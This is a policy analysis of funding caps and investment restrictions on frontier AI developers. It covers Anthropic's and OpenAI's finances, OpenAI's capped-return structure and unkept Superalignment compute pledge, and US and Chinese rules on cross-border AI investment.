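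But developers rarely keep their spending plans fixed. If this one increases its planned spending by 50% a year, it needs $49 billion of outside money in the second year and about $45 billion in the third, so the cap keeps binding. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 looks more like this case of rising spending. Revenue would grow by $70 billion, but cash burn would fall by only $5 billion, which implies about $65 billion of additional spending.

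Anthropic's recent history is closer to the first case. In the first half of 2025, it had an operating loss of $2.14 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later, revenue was 14 times as high and the loss had shrunk to $693 million, although spending on compute had nearly quadrupled. thezvi notes that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A funding cap that would have severely restricted Anthropic in early 2025 would hardly have affected its day-to-day spending in early 2026.

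The slack under a limit on outside money can disappear again if revenue stops growing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases run to 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that they total $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Of that half, $70.7 billion is due in the first year, which leaves around $117 billion a year for the rest of the period to 2030. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October.

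Anthropic's customers haven't made commitments to match its compute obligations. They can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Most pay by usage, and the five largest bring in about a quarter of revenue (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). Meta, one of the largest customers, has been looking to use Claude less as it builds more of its own AI.

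A fixed cap on outside funding would most restrict a developer that was losing customers, and would restrict one less if its models were improving fast and selling well. This is the opposite of what someone trying to slow the most capable AI would want. If a new model could do the work of many employees, its developer might soon earn enough to pay for the next model without investors.

### Proposals to make investment less attractive

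A few proposals would reduce investment without capping it. They are much less developed than the plans to cap compute, and most exist only as posts on internet forums.

One writer suggested in 2023 that governments tax companies' profits from AI. The tax could apply only to AI developers or to any business that uses certain models, and the rate could be as low as 20% or higher than 80%. Part of the revenue could fund non-profit safety research. The writer estimated that about $160 million a year would pay the salaries of all the safety researchers working at the time, roughly 400 people. The writer hoped investors would put less money into AI if they expected to keep less of the profit, as under OpenAI's former return cap, but called these ideas off-the-cuff and warned that a tax in one country wouldn't stop a race elsewhere.

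A profit tax would have little immediate effect on a loss-making company, which would owe nothing yet. The tax would influence investors only if they believed it would still exist when the profits arrived. Tax authorities would also have to work out how much of a bank's profit, for example, comes from its use of AI.

How much a tax on profits discourages research depends on how companies deduct research costs. Suppose the tax is 50% and a research project costs $100 million and later brings in $150 million. A profitable company can deduct the cost from its other profits straight away, so after tax the project costs it $50 million and brings in $75 million. Its return is 50%, the same as without the tax. A loss-making company has no other profits, so it pays the full $100 million and deducts the cost later. It then pays tax on the $50 million gain and keeps $125 million, a return of only 25%.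 This tax would discourage research at OpenAI more than at Google, unless the law also limited deductions or paid loss-making companies for the deductions they couldn't yet use.

A second idea is to make it easy for customers to switch between models. Investors pay for a large training run because they expect the developer to charge more than its computing costs. A developer can do this if its model is better than all the others, or if switching is a nuisance for its customers. Free software that lets programmers replace one company's model with another's would remove that nuisance. The proposal is only a few paragraphs long, but software of this kind already exists. Its author admits that easier switching might speed up the adoption of AI a little.

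Easier switching could also make developers spend more on training, because a developer whose customers can leave easily has to keep its model at least as good as its rivals'. Investors already seem to think this way. They asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, although the company's customers were free to leave. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, an investment firm that put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, expects most of the value in AI to go to whoever is at the frontier.

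The most radical suggestion comes from a forum comment on the AI Futures Project's plans. The commenter would dissolve the frontier developers and ban starting new ones, accepting investment or donations for AI research, and paying AI researchers. The commenter doesn't define AI research or say how to enforce such a ban, and concedes that it isn't feasible at present. The ban on paying researchers would matter more than the ban on investment, because it would also stop research that Google or Meta funds from profits.

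### Newcomers and rich incumbents

Bellamy fears that a slowdown would protect the leading companies, and Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the same complaint to NPR. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, said that rivals that were locked out might have to sell to a leading company or close.

Their objection was to a freeze on AI development, but it applies even more strongly to a funding cap. Suppose a newcomer has $1 billion left from operations and wants to spend $20 billion on research. A ban on outside money would leave it with 5% of its planned spending, while the conglomerate in the table would carry on as before. Newcomers nearly always need outside money because they haven't had time to build up profits.

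A limit on outside money could exempt the first $5 billion each company raises a year. This would protect start-ups that sell specialised products or adapt other companies' models, but it would also keep them small, because catching up with the leaders can require raising more than the exemption allows. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, was close to completing a $12 billion round in October 2026, Nairametrics reports. xAI's round was larger.

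A second reply is that newcomers are already shut out, because hardly any can raise the tens of billions of dollars that frontier research costs. That may be true of new companies, but some established ones also rely on outside money. A funding cap would hurt OpenAI most, even though investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, because its strongest rivals have more cash or a profitable parent.

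People who want a slower race may, like Calero, prefer fewer companies at the frontier. But the remaining companies could charge more and would have more say over how the technology develops.

A rule could avoid favouring incumbents by counting money from a parent company and a developer's own profits towards the limit, but it would then be a spending cap. A pure funding cap can't treat rich and poor developers equally, because its effect depends on how much money each one already has. Developers therefore have an interest in when it starts. For example, a ban on outside money in December 2026, a month after Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, would have given Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI.

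### Compute without fundraising

A developer short of cash may still be able to get compute without selling shares or borrowing, because someone else can buy the chips. Suppose a leasing company borrows $10 billion to buy chips and leases them to a developer for $2.4 billion a year over five years. The developer can use all the chips from the first day without raising any money, though it pays $12 billion in total. A rule that counted only shares and loans would not cover any of this transaction.

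Anthropic already uses an arrangement like this. A separate company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, a figure pieced together from four other companies' filings. That is more than five times the $6.2 billion that Anthropic has borrowed itself. Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Anthropic, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so lenders could turn to Broadcom for most of their money if Anthropic stopped paying. The guarantee matters because Anthropic's own bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the investment grade that many cautious lenders require.

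Data-centre operators provide credit in a similar way. TeraWulf, for example, has signed a twenty-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic will pay up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, thezvi reports. In each case the supplier needs money up front, and Anthropic pays over many years.

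A stricter rule could limit lending to data centres, which could slow Anthropic even while it had plenty of cash. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers depend on finance and credit support from others. If that money became scarce or more expensive, suppliers might deliver the computing capacity late, reduce it or raise the price. But the limit would also affect the many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI. If it covered only banks, investment firms could take over the lending. SpaceX has already agreed a $40 billion deal with one such firm, Apollo, to lease AI chips and servers.

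Suppliers can also fund a developer with compute instead of cash. Nvidia planned to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, and Anthropic runs its models partly on Nvidia chips. If a law banned the share purchase, Nvidia could offer Anthropic $10 billion worth of chips in exchange for shares or later payment. A funding cap would have to put a dollar value on such deals. Regulators couldn't reliably find them by looking at voting power, because suppliers often invest without asking for control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that normally carries no votes and is held mostly by the company's business partners.

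A cloud company could also accept a share of future revenue as payment for compute. Anthropic already pays commission to cloud companies that sell Claude to their own customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The partner fees pay only for sales, but a cloud company might supply research compute free of charge in return for a larger commission. The developer would report lower income, and nothing in its accounts would look like a loan. The cloud company would carry much of a shareholder's risk, because it would be paid only if the models sold.

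Acquisition is the most complete way around a funding cap. A developer that can't raise enough alone can sell itself to a company with large profits, and its research budget then becomes an internal transfer. A cap would give developers that spend more than they earn a reason to merge as xAI did with SpaceX, though that merger had nothing to do with a cap. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count money that the whole group raises, then decide how much of a SpaceX share sale was for rockets and how much was for AI.

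## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its compute pledge

OpenAI capped its investors' returns from 2019 to 2025, and in 2023 it promised a fifth of its compute to safety research. The cap doesn't seem to have limited its spending, and people familiar with the safety team's work say the team never got the promised compute.

### How the return cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Elon Musk, one of the largest donors, gave about $38 million. By 2017 the founders worried that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system as capable as any person, would cost more than donors would give. This history comes from a federal court's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose.

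A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Each investor and employee agreed in advance to a limit on returns, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds as the company made progress (OpenAI, 2019). Ordinary start-ups have no such limit, but OpenAI was moving from a structure in which investors could earn nothing, and it said it aimed to raise billions of dollars for compute and staff.

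A cap on returns deters investors only if it is low relative to the risk they take. Suppose an investor will receive either the maximum return or nothing. If the cap is 100 times the investment, the investor breaks even on average with a 1% chance of success. If the cap is 6 times the investment, the chance has to be about 17%.

Microsoft, which was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019), accepted lower multiples. According to the court order, it invested $1 billion in July 2019 with returns capped at $20 billion, and $2 billion in March 2021 with returns capped at $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a cap of $60 billion rising by 20% a year from January 2025. The 2021 cap was six times the investment, as was the 2023 cap before any increases. That fits Altman's 2021 remark, quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap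 was "single digits now".

Microsoft's three ceilings add up to $92 billion. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports the same figure from documents about the 2023 deal. Once the first investors had their money back, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had earned $92 billion. The other investors and the employees would take another 49% until they had earned about $150 billion. OpenAI would need total profits of about $179 billion to reach Microsoft's limit if the $92 billion includes the recovered $13 billion, and about $205 billion if it doesn't. At a 49% share, the others would reach their limit after about $306 billion of profits. While both groups were taking 49%, at most 2% would be left for the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to lose $544.5 million in 2022, so profits above these limits were a distant prospect.

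### A $10 million stake

TechCrunch illustrated the first-round cap in 2019 with an investment of $10 million, which would have a ceiling of $1 billion. The company valuation at which the stake reaches its ceiling is:

valuation at the ceiling = valuation at entry × 100 ÷ fraction of the stake kept

The last term allows for dilution. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. Sacra, a research firm, puts OpenAI's valuation at $1 billion when Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman invested. At that price, $10 million bought 1% of the company, and without dilution the stake would be worth $1 billion once OpenAI was worth $100 billion. If four later rounds each gave 20% of the company to new investors, the first investor would keep 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the original share. OpenAI would then have to be worth about $244 billion for the stake to reach $1 billion.

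OpenAI passed both marks while the cap was still in place. Investors were discussing a valuation of about $100 billion in August 2024, when Fortune (2024) described the profit shares on offer, and the October 2025 restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion. On paper, the cap had probably begun to matter to the earliest investors shortly before OpenAI removed it. However, Sacra's figure is unaudited, and an entry valuation of $3 billion would triple both marks. A valuation also reflects profits investors hope for, and OpenAI had no profits to pay out.

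The 20% yearly rise would have raised the cap substantially. In January 2023, The Decoder summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI would replace its fixed cap with one that could grow by 20% a year. The court order confirms the rise for Microsoft's $10 billion investment. It is less clear whether the rise also applied to first-round investors, so the middle column below is hypothetical.

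| Yearly rises | Ceiling on a $10 million first-round stake | Ceiling on Microsoft's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 | $1.2 billion | $72 billion |
| 5 | $2.5 billion | $149 billion |
| 10 | $6.2 billion | $372 billion |

After the cap had risen ten times, the $10 million stake would reach it only when OpenAI was worth $619 billion, or about $1.5 trillion with the dilution assumed above. The cap on Microsoft's investment would have risen for the tenth time in January 2034, and to reach it then, Microsoft would have had to earn about 39% a year for eleven years. Very few investments do that well, so a cap at this level takes little away from a patient investor.

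Musk argued in court that the 2023 deal had removed the profit caps. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it never ruled on the argument, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

### Whether the cap limited fundraising or spending

There is little sign that the cap limited fundraising before 2024. Microsoft's $10 billion investment was about 18 times OpenAI's projected expenses for 2022. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That equals the sum of its three ceilings. Microsoft seems to have planned on earning the maximum and found that attractive enough to invest. It might have paid more for an uncapped stake, but we can't tell without an uncapped OpenAI for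 comparison.

A cap on the multiple also does not limit the amount raised. An investor who wants to earn more can put in more money, as Microsoft did twice, and each new investment has its own cap.

By late 2024, investors were asking OpenAI to change its structure. OpenAI announced that December that it would, and Fortune (2024) reported that its unusual structure was making it harder to raise money. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. Losing that $10 billion would have hurt OpenAI, but the sum is less than a quarter of the $45 billion the company was later on track to burn in 2026.

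Investors in the two most recent rounds had a stronger threat. They could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in charge, apparently without addressing those rights. The reported condition concerned nonprofit control, so it is weak evidence about the cap on returns alone.

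OpenAI collected much of this money before it changed its structure. In Kornai's terms, the cap had become soft, because investors could expect OpenAI to rewrite it. The cap also never applied to spending, so OpenAI could spend everything it raised on research.

### Why OpenAI dropped it and what the nonprofit lost

OpenAI gave its reason for removing the cap in a May 2025 blog post quoted by Mint. The capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not when there were many strong AGI companies. OpenAI presumably meant that investors could now invest in a rival without a cap. But competition should also reduce profits, and a cap costs investors little if profits are unlikely to reach it. If investors cared much about removing the cap, they probably thought OpenAI might do well enough to hit it. Or they may just have wanted ordinary shares, which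 are easier to value and sell.

The change took effect on 28 October 2025 through a recapitalisation, in which everyone with a claim on the company exchanged it for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft got roughly 27%.

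Microsoft's new stake was worth $135 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The old caps on its returns, after their first 20% rise, totaled $104 billion, so the stake was immediately worth more on paper than the old terms would have let Microsoft earn at that point. In exchange, Microsoft had given up its claim to 49% of early profits and accepted a smaller share with no upper limit. In May 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the two companies had capped OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft at $38 billion in total, but those payments are a commercial fee, not a return on shares.

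*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls the end of the caps an "enormous loss" and argues that they might eventually have delivered trillions of dollars to the nonprofit. The table gives a rough comparison to show when that would be true. An OpenAI witness in the Musk case put the total cap for all investors at "north of $250 billion". The table assumes a cap of exactly $250 billion, with everything above it going to the nonprofit, and compares that amount with the nonprofit's 26% stake. All figures are in billions of dollars.

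| OpenAI's total payout to all owners | Nonprofit's part under a fixed cap | Nonprofit's part if the cap had risen 20% a year for ten years | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 0 | 130 |
| 2,000 | 1,750 | 452 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 3,452 | 1,300 |

Under a fixed cap, the nonprofit would have received more than it would from its shares once payouts passed about $338 billion. If the whole cap had risen for ten years, that threshold would have been about $2.1 trillion. The critics are therefore right if OpenAI earns several trillion dollars, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The table leaves out any later dilution of the nonprofit's 26% stake, as well as the caps of investors who joined after 2023, which would have reduced the amount the nonprofit received under the cap. It also leaves out the Foundation's right to extra shares if OpenAI's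 share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

OpenAI's defence is that the nonprofit gets its money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI risks. Under the old terms, investors would have been paid before the nonprofit received most of its money. Only money that arrives before AGI could pay for work on making it safe.

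### The 20% compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could get AI systems much smarter than themselves to follow human intent. In the summary at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem as a whole, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

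The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so all the compute it acquired later remained free for other work. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, as the earlier comparison of limits assumed, the pledged amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Even if kept in full, the pledge would hardly have restricted research on making models more capable.

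OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to the promised 20%. Its compute came from ordinary budgets that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of these people said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence in the company. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

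OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike after he wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They thanked him and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. The passages Kahn quotes are about testing models, not the 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous but agreed on the main point, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name, though not the percentage.

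Even this evidence doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have been due 2,000 chips in the first year on the first reading, 500 on the second, and 100 or 200 on the third. An allocation of 300 chips would have been too small on the first two readings and more than enough on the third.

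To check the compute pledge, an outsider would also need to know how many chips OpenAI counted as secured, and whether that included chips ordered but not yet received. If other teams' alignment work counted too, the Superalignment team's budget alone would not be enough to tell whether OpenAI had kept the pledge. If OpenAI had instead promised 2,000 chips every quarter for a published list of projects, an auditor could have checked whether it kept that promise.

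Because the pledge had no schedule, OpenAI could also wait and meet it with a smaller share of its compute. If its compute tripled every year, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 270,000 chips at the start of the fourth year, in July 2026. Running 2,000 of them for that year, less than 1% of the total, would meet the whole pledge on the 5% reading.

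## American and Chinese limits on cross-border investment in AI companies

Since January 2025, the United States has barred Americans from buying private stakes in some Chinese AI companies. This caps funding from a single source, and the government imposed it for national security, not to slow AI everywhere. In 2026, Chinese regulators reportedly told several leading developers to refuse American money unless the state approved it. Both restrictions probably reduce American investment, but there is little sign that they have left the leading Chinese developers short of money.

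### Who may not invest in what

President Biden ordered restrictions on U.S. investment in China in August 2023, and the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024) set out the detailed rule. The rule covers investment in chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

U.S. Treasury (2024) defines "U.S. persons" as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. They must also take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making banned investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve such a deal, but can step aside and let colleagues decide.

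The rule covers purchases of shares, debt that converts into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China and some stakes in foreign funds. It covers a loan to a Chinese developer only if the lender also gets a share of profits, a board seat or similar rights.

For AI, the rule has two tiers. Americans may not invest in a company that develops:

- a system trained with more than 10^25 operations
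- a system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA
- a system meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance

American investors may invest in a Chinese company whose largest AI system took between 10^23 and 10^25 operations to train, but they must notify the Treasury. They must also notify it if the company's systems are smaller but intended for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

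DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the general limit. If DeepSeek had trained nothing larger and the model wasn't meant for a banned use, an American could have bought a stake in the company but would have had to report the purchase. Such investments are banned, however, if the company is on certain government lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it.

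Investors who must notify the Treasury of a deal don't need its permission. They can report the deal up to 30 days after completing it, and the programme has no case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Investors have to work out for themselves which tier a company belongs to. A start-up may not want to reveal how much compute it used, but an investor who doesn't make reasonable inquiries can still be liable.

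The rule applies based on what a company does, so a developer can't get around it by promising to spend American money on offices. This closes one loophole that exists because money is fungible, but the company can still replace the American investor with someone else.

### The exceptions

Americans may buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, as long as they get no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. The money usually goes to another shareholder, not the company. But demand from American buyers can push up the share price, which lets the company raise more money when it issues new shares.

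Americans may put up to $2 million each into a foreign fund that invests in restricted companies. A fund with 100 Americans investing the maximum could hold $200 million of their money, provided nobody had set it up to evade the rule. Americans may invest more than $2 million if the fund promises in a contract not to use their money for restricted deals.

Such a promise may change little. Suppose a foreign fund has $500 million from an American pension scheme and $500 million from investors elsewhere, and plans to put half the total into batteries and half into Chinese AI. It can assign the American money to batteries and the rest to AI, and make the same investments it had planned. Without the American money, the fund would have had only $500 million to divide between the two.

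An American company can also buy out all the Chinese owners of a business, if the business no longer counts as Chinese under the rule afterwards. This makes sense for national security, because the technology is no longer under Chinese ownership. A rule meant to slow AI would have much less reason to allow such buyouts, because a small developer could continue its work with a richer owner's money.

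### The 2025 law and the proposed ban

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which runs for seven years. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries and lets the government impose sanctions on some companies with Chinese ties, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also allows the Treasury to publish a database of restricted companies, which would make them easier for investors to identify.

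In October 2026, the Treasury proposed rules under the Act that would drop the compute thresholds and ban covered investment in any company that develops AI in the listed countries. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because a September executive order required agencies to do so. This table compares the two versions for companies that are not on any government list and make products for ordinary civilian use.

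| What the Chinese company does | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trains a model with 10^23 to 10^25 operations | Allowed with notification | Banned |
| Trains only smaller models | Mostly unrestricted | Banned |
| Sells an AI agent built on another company's model | Depends on how much it changed the model | Banned |
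| Uses another company's model only for its own internal work | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

The ban would probably reach most companies based in China with an AI-enabled product, including makers of mobile robots and self-driving cars, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The Treasury explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". It abandoned its own threshold less than two years after it took effect, which weakens the case for slowing AI with a fixed limit on training compute. A flat ban is easier to apply, but it restricts investment in makers of robot vacuum cleaners much as it restricts investment in frontier developers.

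Listed shares would stay exempt, so the ban would fall mostly on private investment, including venture capital and money raised before a stock-market listing, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Public comments were due by 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The two-tier system still applies until the final rules take effect, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

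The Treasury announced its first fine under the programme in October 2026. Amidi, an American company, had to pay $200,000 for not reporting that a Chinese fund it controlled had put about $92,000 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment seems to have been legal, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, so it can evidently catch small investments.

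It is hard to say how many deals the US outbound investment programme misses. Congress authorised up to $150 million to run it, but the Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). Large investors still have good reason to comply. The maximum civil fine is the greater of twice the deal's value and a fixed sum, which started at $250,000 and rises with inflation. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell, and deliberate violations can lead to prison.

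### China's approval requirement

China's restriction applies to the companies receiving investment. On 24 April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that regulators had told several private technology companies, including the large-model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American investment unless the government explicitly approved it. The regulators included the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*.

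Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that no Chinese official confirmed it, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it wasn't familiar with the matter. The report describes instructions to particular companies and a plan for wider restrictions, not a published regulation. It is unclear whether China has since adopted a formal rule. Private instructions can still work, because a Chinese start-up has little to gain from defying the agency that oversees its industry.

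The sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, triggered China's move to restrict American investment in its tech firms, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*. Manus had Chinese founders but was registered in Singapore, and Meta agreed in late 2025 to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese critics complained that valuable technology had gone to a rival, and the Chinese government opened an investigation. American officials worry that American money will strengthen Chinese AI companies, while Chinese officials seem to worry that China will lose those companies if they accept it.

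For TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the reported restriction covered secondary sales, in which existing shareholders sell their shares. These sales bring the company no new money, so stopping them wouldn't shrink its research budget. At Moonshot and StepFun, the restriction covered funding rounds, where it could matter more. But it only requires approval, so regulators could let American money in if a company had trouble raising enough at home.

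### American money before the rule

The best-known figures on American investment in Chinese AI come from Ngor Luong and Emily Weinstein of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They counted deals between 2015 and 2021 in Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. Chinese AI companies raised $110 billion in 2,299 deals, and 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17%. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, about 37% of the total, according to Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*.

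The 37%, or $40.2 billion, includes the full value of every deal with an American investor, even the money that came from Chinese and other investors. Nobody knows how much of it was American. If Americans supplied half, their share of all investment was about 18%, and if they supplied a quarter, it was about 9%.

Deals with an American investor were also larger, averaging about $100 million compared with $37 million for the rest. American investors may have helped companies raise more, or they may have joined the rounds of companies that were already doing well.

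Based on these figures, even a complete ban would probably have had a modest effect on total funding. If Americans would otherwise have provided 18% of the money, and other investors replaced three quarters of that, total funding would fall by less than 5%. With no replacement, it would fall by 18%. The loss would be limited to a minority of deals, because most had no American investor.

The CSET data stop three years before the rule took effect, and American venture capital had pulled back from China by the time it did. The well-known Silicon Valley investor Sequoia, for example, had split off its Chinese business, which is now called HSG. American money probably made up a smaller share of investment in 2025 than in the CSET data, and the rule could remove only what was still there.

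### How Chinese developers replaced it

Leading Chinese developers have other sources of money. Zhipu lost access to private American investment almost as soon as the rule took effect, because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. By March, investment funds tied to the city governments of Hangzhou and Zhuhai had invested in it. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its rival MiniMax did the same a day later. Each raised more than $500 million.

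Americans can invest in a Chinese developer again once it lists in Hong Kong, because the outbound rule doesn't cover ordinary purchases of listed shares. The restriction therefore matters most while a company is young and private. It gives Chinese developers another reason to list early, though those spending their cash quickly on compute already have many others.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got much of its money from large Chinese technology companies, especially Alibaba. Such investors can also supply cloud computing and customers. DeepSeek had no venture investors in its early years. High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, paid for its research, so there was no American investment for a ban to cut off. By October 2026, DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion funding round. In the CSET data, all Chinese AI companies together raised an average of about $16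 billion a year.

Some of this money may not have replaced American investment. Hangzhou might have invested in Zhipu anyway, since Chinese cities like to have a successful AI company, and Alibaba's main investment in Moonshot came before the rule. Investors everywhere also became more interested in AI in these years. But with so much other money available in China, the restriction probably didn't bind the leading developers.

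Investors from other countries can also replace American money, as Luong warned before the rule existed. She urged the United States to coordinate with its allies to prevent this, and the COINS Act now directs the government to seek such coordination. The European Union has been considering its own programme, according to Skadden. Allied restrictions would block this substitute funding, but they would not affect investment by Chinese state funds or technology companies.

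### Whether investors bring more than money

Supporters of the restrictions can accept most of this and still defend them, because a good investor also brings advice, contacts and a reputation that attracts staff and customers. The CSET researchers thought that cutting off this help might be a key part of any well-designed restriction. The Treasury agreed, and aimed its rule at investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". This helps explain why the rule exempts listed shares, since someone who buys a few shares in Hong Kong doesn't advise the founders.

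Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, after the US outbound investment rule had taken effect. The Treasury reportedly contacted Benchmark about the deal (Torres Trade Law, *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors*, 2025). Manus agreed to be sold to Meta before the end of the year. Benchmark's contacts may have made that sale easier, though Manus's popular product might have attracted Meta without them.

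Manus already had two Chinese investors, Tencent and HSG. HSG has Sequoia's long experience of building start-ups in China, which the American restrictions don't stop it from using. Tencent runs some of the largest online services in the world. A Chinese founder can very likely get useful business advice from at least one of them.

Chinese AI companies seem able to do frontier research without American investors. DeepSeek built R1 without any venture investors. American backing probably matters more to a company that wants to sell abroad or be acquired by a foreign company. Losing it might make Chinese AI companies less international without making their models much worse.

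### Whether development slowed

A restriction like this could reduce American investment, reduce total investment, and slow AI development. Each effect is harder to achieve than the one before, because other investors can replace the American money and a company with a smaller budget can make better use of its compute.

American investment has probably fallen, but it hasn't stopped. According to A&O Shearman, the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 22 months, or about 55 a year. The CSET data contain about 57 deals a year with an American investor, but the similarity is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. Notifications also cover investments in chip companies, and several investors in one deal may each have to file. They leave out exempt investments and deals that the ban prevented.

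Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek raised large sums, so a serious funding shortage among the leading Chinese companies is unlikely. Smaller companies may have fared worse, since city governments and Alibaba can't back every start-up. Even the leaders might have raised more if American investors had been competing to fund them.

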